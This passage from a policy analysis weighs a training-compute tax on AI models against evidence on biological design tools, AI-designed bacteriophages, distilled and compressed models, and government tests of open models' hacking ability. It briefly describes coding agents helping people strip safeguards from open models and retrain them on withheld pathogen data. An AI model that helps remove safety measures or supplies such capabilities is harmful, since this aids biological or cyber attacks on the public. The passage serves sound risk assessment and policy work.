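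Screening has the longest legislative history of these measures. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a 2023 bill that Congress didn't pass, would have required American suppliers to screen. In 2024 the Biden administration set narrower rules, which required researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules.

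Data controls are in tension with other federal policy. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on huge scientific datasets to speed up research. Axios contrasts the debate over pathogen data with the administration's wish to move fast on AI. Data controls and fast AI development are compatible if officials restrict only the narrow set of data that Bloomfield and colleagues have in mind, but someone has to identify that data before training starts.

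All of this requires staff and equipment. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress provided at least $55 million in the 2026 budget year for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI models. The institute has asked for $73 million for 2027. These sums have to cover all kinds of AI work, not only biosecurity.

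A compute tax could pay for much more, even if it didn't deter any developers. Faivre and Cen compare this use to the fees that American tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation. The money could pay for servers that host risky biological tools, secure storage for restricted data, and better screening software. At the invented rate, the $500 million from one frontier run would be about nine times the institute's 2026 funding for AI research. A tenth of that rate would raise $50 million. Small models would add almost nothing, so a government that wants the tax mainly to pay for oversight can exempt them.

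The revenue would be less steady than it looks, because it would depend on a few companies that could train more efficiently or move their training abroad. Faivre and Cen warn that Congress can spend the money on something unrelated unless the law reserves it for a stated purpose.

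## How much danger comes from biological models trained on modest compute

Higher rates, release charges and direct controls are justified only if small biological models are dangerous enough. There is little evidence on how dangerous they are. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) reported a distinct lack of research evaluating the biosecurity risks of AI-enabled biological tools. Researchers have laboratory results from harmless viruses and a good deal of expert judgement, but nothing they could use to calculate the probability of an attack.

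### Wider access and a higher ceiling

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of AI tool that might help someone misuse biology. Large language models can explain and advise, so they mainly help people who lack expertise. Biological design tools are of little use to someone who couldn't carry out the design, but they might help an expert create something more harmful than any existing biological agent. Biosecurity researchers say that language models "raise the floor" and biological models "raise the ceiling".

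According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), the largest biological training runs use about a hundredth of the compute of frontier runs. A compute tax would therefore fall mostly on frontier models, which widen access to dangerous capabilities, and hardly at all on biological models, which increase the maximum possible harm.

The harm from either kind of model is hard to price in isolation because the two kinds' effects multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people have the skills for an attack, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying one out in a given year, and that an attack would cost others $100 million. The expected cost is $100,000 a year. A language model that raises the number of capable people to 10,000 increases the expected cost to $1 million, and so does a design tool that makes attacks ten times as costly. If both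 exist, the expected cost is $10 million. The first model therefore adds $900,000 and the second adds $9 million, regardless of which comes first. Under a corrective tax based on added harm, the second developer would pay ten times as much as the first, although neither contributed more than the other.

Sandbrink's two categories are also less separate than they were in 2023. Coding agents are language models that can write and run programs and complete long tasks with little supervision. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, April 2026) describes three ways in which they connect the two kinds of tool. First, an agent can operate a biological model for a user who couldn't do it alone, and it can let an expert try far more designs. Second, it can help someone remove the safeguards from an open model. Third, it might help people build new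 biological models, including ones meant for harm. Building a biological model is not always a huge job even now. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model that matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3.

Righetti and colleagues also found that in one weekend, for about $760, a non-biologist with a coding agent could retrain an open genomic model on data that its developers had withheld for safety reasons. The non-biologist was one of the authors and had worked as an AI engineer, so the result doesn't show that a complete beginner could do it. The study had no control group, and the improvement on viruses outside the new training data was not statistically significant. The authors think the retrained model currently poses a low risk of misuse, because other public models already do better at some tasks relevant to misuse,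 but this leaves open how risky those other models are.

At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, $760 buys about 10²¹ FLOP, and the tax on that at the invented rate would be roughly $1,100. The tax would more than double the cost of the weekend's work, but it would still be a small sum for anyone serious about causing harm.

Agents create another problem for any tax that a developer pays only once, at training. A biological model from 2024 may become easier to misuse in 2027 because another company releases a better agent, even if nobody trains the biological model any further. Supporters of a narrow tax can reply that the best agents are very large models, so a tax on the largest runs reaches part of this danger. This is a good reply as long as capable agents remain expensive to train.

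### Sixteen working viruses

Samuel King and colleagues used genomic language models, which learn patterns in DNA much as chatbots learn patterns in text, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. According to Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), the team tested 285 designs in the laboratory and 16 worked, or just under 6%. The working viruses grew in two related strains of *E. coli* but in none of the six other strains tested. The models' developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data.

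Each designed genome that worked differed from its nearest natural relative by 67 to 392 mutations, and the most unusual one would count as a new species under some definitions. Mixtures of the new viruses also killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. Such mixtures could eventually help doctors treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* collects several independent opinions on the study, which *Science* published in August 2026. Simon Jackson, who leads a research group on bacteriophage therapy, called the work an early proof of concept. He noted that half of the working viruses had acquired mutations, which suggests that natural evolution had improved on the AI's designs. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist, thought the risk was lower than with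 ordinary language models because scientists have to test the genomes one by one and most fail. He also doubted that the success rate would improve dramatically, because such models have limited data.

Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University were more worried. In a commentary summarised in CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, they warned that people can now compose viral genomes with AI but lack the rules to govern this safely. They argued that nobody should use such models to generate genomes for viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, because existing countermeasures might not contain the resulting viruses.

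These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because García Ojalvo was judging the method as it stands, while Inglesby and Hanke worried about what people might do with the same method and different data. A low success rate doesn't rule out harm, since a single working design could cause it. But the success rate for a bacteriophage is weak evidence of the rate for a human virus, because the team chose a small, thoroughly studied virus with 11 genes and could test designs quickly on harmless bacteria.

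Other research suggests caution about extrapolating. *From prompts to genomes* (2026) distinguishes a statistically plausible sequence from a genome that works. For a virus, whether the genome works depends on its host and how its genetic material is packaged, among other things. *LAMBDA* (2026), which introduces a test for genomic language models, cites several recent studies that question how much these models have learned about DNA.

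### What the tools can't yet design

In March 2025, before the bacteriophage results, the National Academies' committee reported on three harmful uses of biological AI tools. The first was designing simple molecules such as toxins. Existing tools could already do this, but the committee expected any harm to be local rather than epidemic. The second was modifying an existing pathogen to make it more virulent. Tools might be able to model a few specific features related to virulence, but the data was insufficient and the biology too complicated for them to do much more. The third was designing a new virus from scratch. The committee concluded that no available tool could do this and that no known dataset was sufficient to train one.

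King and colleagues' result seems to contradict the last conclusion, at least if that conclusion covers bacteriophages. However, the team used a natural virus as a template, so it is debatable whether they designed anything from scratch. The committee was also mainly concerned with threats that could cause an epidemic in people, and a virus that infects only *E. coli* couldn't do that. The conclusion probably still holds for human viruses, although the bacteriophage study makes it less safe to assume it will hold for long.

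The committee also stressed that AI does not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical organism. American policy reflects this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk research doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless it involves entities of concern, such as certain foreign countries. The report adds that the national DNA screening policy that followed in November puts the duties on suppliers and customers instead of model developers.

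RAND's index may seem more alarming, since it rates 13 of the 57 leading tools as Red. RAND says several of these have functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. But RAND was identifying the tools that deserve the most concern, whereas the committee asked whether any tool is good enough to produce an epidemic threat. A tool can be among the most concerning and still be far from able to produce such a threat.

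Developers publish little evidence about whether their biological models are dangerous. Epoch AI's 2026 database covers 1,196 biological models released since September 2024, including some general language models. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the information from published papers, though people checked every entry that reported a safeguard. Developers reported testing only 2.3% of the models for dangerous capabilities before release, and most of those were frontier language models. Excluding frontier language models, only 1.4% have any documented safeguards. Because so few tests are reported, the lack of alarming results for small biological models is weak evidence that they are safe.

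### Compute or data?

Righetti and colleagues give a reason to doubt that compute is what limits dangerous capabilities in biology, which weakens the case for taxing it. They estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 cloud prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware. Its training data, a public archive of protein structures that scientists built up over decades, cost about $12 billion. A tax that doubled the price of compute would add $50,000 to the cost of retraining the model, about 0.0004% of the cost of the data.

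This comparison is slightly misleading, because AlphaFold's developers didn't pay the $12 billion. Other people had to spend it before a model like AlphaFold was possible. For anyone who relies on public data, the data is free and compute may be one of the larger bills. The $12 billion is a better guide to the cost of capabilities that don't exist yet and would require someone to produce the data first, though a narrow harmful capability might need far less data than AlphaFold did.

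Epoch AI also thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and that compute might matter even less for capabilities related to misuse. For example, the genomic model Evo 2 is one of the largest biological models, with 40 billion parameters, but its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Despite its size, it performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*.

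The best case for a compute threshold comes from biological foundation models, which are large models that learn general patterns from unlabelled data. *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025), an appendix to the National Academies' report, defines them partly by their getting better as the model and its dataset grow. Epoch AI's 2024 survey likewise found that protein language models had benefited greatly from more compute and parameters. If this continues, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could do things that no model trained with 10²³ FLOP can, and a compute threshold would be a useful warning.

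But Hie's definition includes growth in data as well as in model size, and the two are hard to separate. A developer who doubles the training data also doubles the compute, so compute and performance would rise together even if the extra data caused most of the improvement.

Protein and DNA sequences are plentiful, but measurements of protein structure and function are scarce. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public databases held about seven billion protein sequences, roughly ten times as many as the leading models had used. GenBank, a large public database of DNA sequences, grew by 31% between 2022 and 2023, while the archive of experimentally determined protein structures grew by only 6.5%, because measuring a structure is slow. Most protein sequences also come without detailed information about what the protein does. Developers can use more compute to train on the unused sequences, but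 that won't supply the missing measurements.

Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, but they are uncertain and expect the answer to vary between problems in biology. They quote Halstead's warning that some models might substantially help with a narrow, harmful task after training on small amounts of both compute and data. If such models exist, a compute tax and a data control would probably both miss them. Companies and governments are also adding to the supply of data by paying for large new datasets, some of which could be useful for harm as well as medicine.

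On balance, the evidence suggests that the main limit on dangerous biological capabilities is data rather than compute. But most of that evidence comes from a few protein and genomic models, all trained with far less compute than a frontier language model. Nobody can rule out that a biological model a thousand times larger would find patterns in ordinary sequences that smaller models miss.

### Biology's compute has grown more slowly

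A compute tax would soon apply to biological models anyway if they were about to become as large as frontier language models. In 2024 this looked possible, because Epoch AI had found that their training compute was growing eight- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's later analyses show less dramatic growth. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov examined more than 360 models and found that training compute grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021, then more slowly.

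Epoch AI then fitted separate trends to protein language models, which learn to generate sequences, and to specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predict particular properties. Training compute grew 3.7-fold a year for leading protein language models after May 2021, and 2.2-fold a year for leading specialised models after May 2022. The table shows how long training compute would take to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at each rate. The first two rows start from xTrimoPGLM-100B, at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the last starts from AlphaFold 3, at 1.38 × 10²³ FLOP. The ranges in brackets reflect Epoch AI's uncertainty about the growth rates.

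| Type of model | Growth in training compute per year | Years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Biological sequence models, 2024 estimate | 8- to 10-fold | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Protein language models, later estimate | 3.7-fold (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.2 (1.6 to 4.1) |
| Specialised models, later estimate | 2.2-fold (1.1 to 7.4) | 5.4 (2.1 to 45) |

The later estimates are rough because they rest on only 18 protein language models and 17 specialised ones. The samples are this small because Epoch AI counted only models that were among the four largest of their type when they appeared. When it counted the ten largest instead, it estimated growth for specialised models at 4.3-fold a year, with a range from 0.3 to 22, which is too wide to be useful.

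The training compute of the largest biological models seems to have grown less than 3.7-fold a year since mid-2023, when xTrimoPGLM-100B finished training. Starting from that model, growth of 3.7-fold a year would have reached nearly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by early 2026, and eightfold growth would have passed 10²⁶. But the highest compute estimate in Epoch AI's 2026 database is only about 10²⁴. The comparison is a little unfair because xTrimoPGLM-100B was already a few times larger than its rivals, which makes later growth look slow. The database also has compute estimates for only a small share of its models, and Epoch AI knows little about what drug companies train privately.

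A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would owe $1 million at the invented rate, or nothing if the first 10²⁵ FLOP were exempt. Epoch AI says a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs in the high millions of dollars, so the tax would add modestly to the cost. Frontier compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. If the exemption rose with it, biological models would fall further below the exemption every year.

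There are two plausible reasons for the slowdown. Universities produce most published biological models and may have run out of money for bigger ones. In that case, extra compute could still be valuable, and a rich company or government might one day pay for a much larger model. Alternatively, developers may have found that extra compute didn't help enough. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that Meta and Google DeepMind regularly used ten or a hundred times as much compute on other models as on their protein models. Both companies had enough compute to train larger protein models and apparently chose not to, which is some evidence for the second explanation. It isn't conclusive, since a company may expect a bigger protein model to be better but not profitable.

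### What would settle the question

Let C be a model's training compute, Q a measure of how useful its training data is for causing harm, and H its expected outside cost. A simple way to describe the dispute is

H = k × C^β × Q

where k is a constant and β measures how strongly harm depends on compute. A flat tax per FLOP is right only if β is 1 and Q is the same for every model. If β is 0.3, ten times the compute only doubles the expected harm. If β is close to zero, compute tells the government nothing that it couldn't learn better by looking at the data.

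Researchers could estimate the effect of compute by training several models on identical data, with compute ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and comparing the share of each model's designs that work. They could do this safely with bacteriophages. If the share rose steadily from 5% at the lowest compute to 50% at the highest, compute would clearly matter for this kind of task. If it stayed near 5%, compute would be a poor guide to what genomic models can do.

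The opposite experiment keeps compute about the same and changes the data. The two versions of ESM3 come close to this, and the one trained on filtered data was much worse at predicting viral fitness. That result is evidence against using compute to measure danger, but it comes from one family of models and would be more persuasive if other developers found the same thing.

An easier check would use RAND's index. If the 13 Red tools were mostly the largest in their categories, compute could at least help officials choose which models to inspect. But even a low threshold would be of little use if Red tools were as common among models trained with 10²⁰ FLOP as among those trained with 10²³. RAND's bands depend partly on how available a tool is, so this comparison should use only RAND's assessments of what the tools can do.

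Good results on all these tests would still support a threshold more than a flat tax, because a model that doubles its score might be twice as dangerous or might be the first one capable enough to be dangerous at all.

The National Academies' committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials watch for new datasets as an early sign of new capabilities. For example, if scientists established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the government would check whether AI models could predict virulence. It could also record the training compute of each model that passed, to test more directly whether compute is a useful warning sign. If models of 10²² FLOP passed within months of the data's release, compute would have given no warning. If only models above 10²⁵ FLOP passed, and smaller ones trained on the same data kept failing, a compute tax would target the right models.

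## How much danger comes from small cyber models and compressed general models

People who warn about small AI models in hacking and fraud may mean models that take little compute to train, models that take little compute to run, or models that anyone can download. The difference matters for a training-compute tax. The developer of a model that took little compute to train owes almost nothing in any country. A model that runs on a laptop may have taken a lot of compute to train, and its developer may have paid tax on all of it. Training a downloadable model may have cost millions of dollars, and a government could have taxed that training run if the developer was in its jurisdiction.

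### Cheap to run but costly to train

A language model with fewer parameters takes less compute to run but not necessarily less to train, because developers often train small models on more data to make up for their size. Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, has about an eighth as many parameters as Meta's Llama 2-70B, released a year earlier. Yet it scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one number. Gemma takes almost 90% less compute per token to run, but Epoch AI's estimates imply that its training took a little over half as much compute as Llama's, because it was trained on about four times as many tokens.

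The table applies the invented rate of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP to some of Epoch AI's estimates. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Tax | Tax with the first 10²⁵ FLOP free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Closed | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 | $500 million | $490 million |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | $66 million | $56 million |
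| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | $5.8 million | $0 |
| GLM-4.7 (December 2025) | Open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 145 | $4.4 million | $0 |
| Llama 2-70B (July 2023) | Open | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113 | $810,000 | $0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | Open | 5.5 × 10²³ | none | $550,000 | $0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (June 2024) | Open | 4.3 × 10²³ | 120 | $430,000 | $0 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the most difficult case for the tax. It scores about as well as GPT-5, which came out nearly six months earlier, but by estimates it took less than a tenth of the compute to train. At Heim and Koessler's price, that compute cost about $4 million, a lot by a university's standards. Moonshot would still owe nothing under a 10²⁵ threshold, and an American tax probably wouldn't apply to it anyway.

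### How quickly language models have shrunk

In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) measured how large an open model has to be to do well on standard tests. He collected results for more than 5,000 open language models from a leaderboard run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks of skills such as mathematics and following instructions. For each date, he took all the models above a given score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below.

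The model size needed to score 35% on the leaderboard, where the best model scored 52%, fell about tenfold in a year. Llama models of every size also improved, and their scores converged towards about 45%.

Puri counts parameters, so his result shows that models now need less compute to run. It doesn't show a tenfold fall in training compute, as the comparison between Gemma and Llama shows. He acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, which would make small models look more useful than they are. The newest Llama release in his data is from December 2024, so the year he measured probably ended in early 2025.

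### Fraud and propaganda on home computers

Puri then estimated how much computing power someone would need to repeat four kinds of digital attack with small open models. He based the estimates on real cases. In one, people impersonating employees of the network company Ubiquiti took more than $46 million from it in 2015. In another, a network of automated accounts posted about 65,000 messages about Brexit. The others were voice-cloning scams and DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures.

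Most of his estimates fell within the capacity of a single Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip, or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. Ten V100s, which he says a buyer could get on eBay for thousands of dollars, would have covered even his highest estimates. He had already multiplied his upper estimates by ten to allow for work he might have overlooked, such as researching the victims.

These calculations assume that a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters is capable enough for the task, which Puri admits is not fully proven. He cites some evidence, including an experiment in which open models with seven billion parameters were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. A small model can probably write a convincing fraudulent email.

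But these harms are far short of the $1 trillion catastrophe imagined earlier. Criminals defrauded Ubiquiti in 2015, before modern language models existed, so the added risk from a small model is that more people can attempt such frauds, and at lower cost. The total loss could be large, which is a reason for better fraud prevention but only a weak reason to tax the training of every small language model.

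Puri reports that five ordinary uses of AI in business and science each take more compute than any of the campaigns, so a compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would hit legitimate users first. His figures only partly support this. His assumptions about the Brexit campaign imply a total of between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training an ad recommendation system takes clearly more, at 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸. But transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre takes at most 10¹⁴, and checking a 1,000-person company's email for phishing takes at most 10¹⁵, both less than the campaign.

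Puri's policy conclusion still holds after the correction, because the harmful and harmless uses overlap so much that no compute limit could separate them. It also applies to taxes. A training-compute tax would miss all the compute Puri counts for the campaigns, which goes into running models, but could cover the training run for the advertising system. Even if the tax also applied to running models, the whole Brexit campaign would owe between 1 and 60 cents at the invented rate.

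### Compression and distillation

Developers can shrink a model after training it. One common method, quantization, stores each parameter less precisely. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough to fit on a good laptop. The compressed model usually performs slightly worse. Since the conversion needs little or no training, a training-compute tax would add almost nothing to what the original developer paid.

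In distillation, a developer records a capable teacher model's answers to many questions, then trains a separate, smaller student model to give the same answers. Sometimes the student also learns the probability the teacher gave to each possible next token, which contains more information than the answer alone. The student can learn a problem-solving method from worked examples, without the enormous training run the teacher needed to learn it.

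Suppose a teacher model has 500 billion parameters and took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It generates 100 billion tokens of answers, and a student model with 10 billion parameters trains on them. Generating the answers takes two operations per parameter for each token, or about 10²³ FLOP (2 × 500 billion × 100 billion). Training the student takes six, or 6 × 10²¹ FLOP (6 × 10 billion × 100 billion). The student's developer owes $6,000 in tax, or $106,000 if the law also counts the compute used to generate the answers. The teacher's developer owes $500 million for training the teacher.

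The student's training compute therefore measures the effort of copying an ability, which may be tiny compared with the effort of creating it. When the formula for biological models, H = k × C^β × Q, is applied to a distilled model, C leaves out the teacher's compute, and the results of that compute count in Q, the usefulness of the training data. A tax on lineage compute would add the teacher's compute back to C, but it would tax the teacher's training run again for every student.

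A student model is rarely as good as its teacher at everything, and it learns most about the subjects that its developer asks about and the teacher answers questions on. This could significantly limit the student's hacking ability if companies block dangerous requests to their best models.

### Open models trail by months

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared how well open and closed models could hack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two leading open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

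AISI used 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

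The open models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Open models trail closed ones by a similar amount in general ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on the ECI between January and May 2026, or six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's. It thinks both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

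AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April 2026. The first evidence suggested that they might not do so soon. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study by AISI and the American government's testing centre, found that Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any program on the target. The most capable models did so in about half of the 41 cases.

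The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models. This is plausible because the public versions of those models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a student model trained on their outputs might see few good examples. Without evidence about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, though, this remains a guess.

Then Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, after delaying publication of the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). On the same Chrome benchmark, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but withheld from the public, managed 56. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports these figures from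 tests by Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and favours caution about open weights. But Anthropic's report on the tests, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), notes that the American testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking.

A single benchmark may overstate the model's ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability and finds a longer lag. Overall, the gap seems to be about four to seven months, which leaves little time between the taxed training run that first produces an ability and an open release that makes something similar available to everyone.

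### Tests of cheaper models

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3. According to Kumari, the model built a working attack on Chrome from publicly known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. This shows that an attacker can run a useful model cheaply. It is much weaker evidence that someone could train one cheaply, because developers often distil their smaller models from their larger ones.

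Epoch AI's researchers tested the full-sized GLM-5.3 against the Firefox browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model compromised six recent releases and that an attack needed about $1,000 of compute. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, adds that the researchers failed to do the same to Chrome after spending about $100,000. Mozilla fixed the Firefox flaw on 27 October.

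GLM-5.3 is a large general model and GLM-5.3-Flash comes from the same family, so neither result is about a narrow cyber model like PassGAN, the small password-guessing network from 2017. If these models are dangerous, the main problem for a tax is that their developer is in another country, though its training runs may also be below the threshold.

Large general models are still ahead on the hardest tests. In December 2026, AISI described a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were present, and a mistake in the network's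 set-up gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar limit for open models. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 was more reliable than GLM-5.2 at long attacks but had no verified success on the harder of two sets of tests. For hacking, this pattern supports a tax on the largest training runs, because the most serious abilities seem to appear there first.

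### Acceleration or catastrophe

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that open models with these abilities cause catastrophes. He argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more attacks, but not a sudden change in the kind of harm they do.

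A wave of newly disclosed software flaws that people called "Black October" followed soon afterwards, along with a suspected multibillion-dollar theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He notes that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. With the Firefox attack, for instance, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a particular website. Lambert acknowledges that he isn't a security expert, and a few weeks without a disaster is weak evidence about a rare event. A bad month for software security also doesn't show that open models caused the problems.

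His point about stages also helps explain when a narrow model would matter. If an attack has 32 steps and attackers have an independent 95% chance of completing each one, they succeed about 19% of the time. A narrow model that makes one step certain raises this only to 20%. But if attackers have a 95% chance on 31 steps and only a 5% chance on one difficult step, they succeed about 1% of the time. A narrow model that raises their chance on the difficult step to 90% raises overall success to 18%. A low-compute model that helps with only one difficult step could therefore be very dangerous, provided that attackers can't already get the same help elsewhere.

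### A test that would settle it

Researchers could test how much danger a narrow cyber model adds by comparing attackers who have the best open general model with attackers who also have the narrow model. Both groups would have the same time, money and skill, and they would attack an isolated copy of a well-defended network with human defenders on duty. A third group with only the narrow model would show whether it is useful alone. If the second group did barely better than the first, the narrow model would add little risk, however well it did on a benchmark.

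The narrow model would have to be trained without another model's weights or answers. Otherwise, its success might only show that it had acquired an ability from a large training run. As with biological models, researchers would also need versions trained with different amounts of compute to find out whether compute is a useful guide to the danger.

Ten attempts per model, the number AISI used for The Last Ones, would be too few. A model that fails all ten could still have a success rate as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price of $168 per run, 300 automated runs would cost about $50,000, although human attackers and defenders would make the full experiment much more expensive.

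Breaking into one company isn't a catastrophe, so the experiment would also have to measure the damage. Researchers could use copies of the systems that run hospitals or power grids, and record how many an attacker disables and how long the operators take to restore them. A narrow model would be a catastrophic risk in its own right if it made long outages at many sites substantially more likely. If operators usually restored service within hours, the risk would be in the same category as fraud and ordinary cybercrime, which can be very costly but don't call for a tax designed to prevent catastrophes.

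## Whether a tax authority can tell which category a model belongs to

If further tests showed that certain small models did deserve a higher rate, officials would have to decide which models those were. With a multiplier of 10, a developer could save 90% of its tax by keeping its model out of the higher-rate category. A reporting rule gives developers much less reason to exploit its definitions, because avoiding the rule saves them only some testing and paperwork.

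### What "primarily biological" leaves out

President Biden's executive order applied its stricter threshold only to models trained primarily on biological sequence data, and Epoch AI noticed that this wording left a gap. Galactica-120B, a language model that Meta built for scientists in 2022, was large enough to cross that threshold and was trained on two large biological databases, UniProt and RefSeq. The threshold probably did not apply to it because most of its training data was text.

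A larger general model could train on far more biological data and still not be classed as a biological model. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 7 billion protein sequences in public databases average about 200 amino acids each. At one token per amino acid, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. A model of 10²⁵ FLOP typically trains on about ten trillion tokens, so nearly every known protein sequence could be included and make up only 14% of the data.

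Epoch AI conjectures that a general model of this kind might match or beat smaller models trained only on biology. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which general models struggled to outdo specialised ones. But even if the general model only matched a specialised one, its developer would pay the ordinary tax rate for the same ability, while the specialised model's developer would pay ten times as much per FLOP.

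Even the 14% figure depends on whether officials count tokens or characters. A token of English text averages about four characters, so the protein share would be only about 4% if measured in characters. It is also unclear whether "sequence data" includes files of three-dimensional protein structures or written instructions about proteins, like those used to train Llama-molinst-protein-7b.

### Paying for filler

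Peppin and colleagues warn that developers can easily manipulate a definition based on the percentage of biological data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP and spends 51% of that compute on biological data. At the invented rate of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the ordinary tax is $600,000, and a multiplier of 10 raises it to $6 million. If the developer uses 4% more compute to train the model on something harmless, such as encyclopedia articles, the biological share falls to 49% (51 ÷ 104). The multiplier then no longer applies, and the tax is $624,000.

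If the original compute cost $6 million, as it may have for xTrimoPGLM-100B, the filler costs $240,000 and saves almost $5.4 million in tax. The model would probably keep nearly everything it had learned about biology.

Dilution costs more the further biological data's share of training compute is above half. If that share is s, reducing it to half requires extra training equal to 2s − 1 times the original run. That is 2% at a share of 51%, 20% at 60%, and 100% for a purely biological model. On the same cost assumption, the developer of a purely biological model would have to spend another $6 million on compute to save $4.8 million in tax. At Heim and Koessler's much lower price of 70 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the extra training would cost $420,000, far less than the tax it would save.

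The trick takes even less compute if the law measures each data type's share of the dataset instead of its share of the compute. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 billion tokens of protein data ten times, then on 101 billion tokens of text once. Text makes up just over half of the dataset but adds only about 10% to the compute.

### Taxing each part at its own rate

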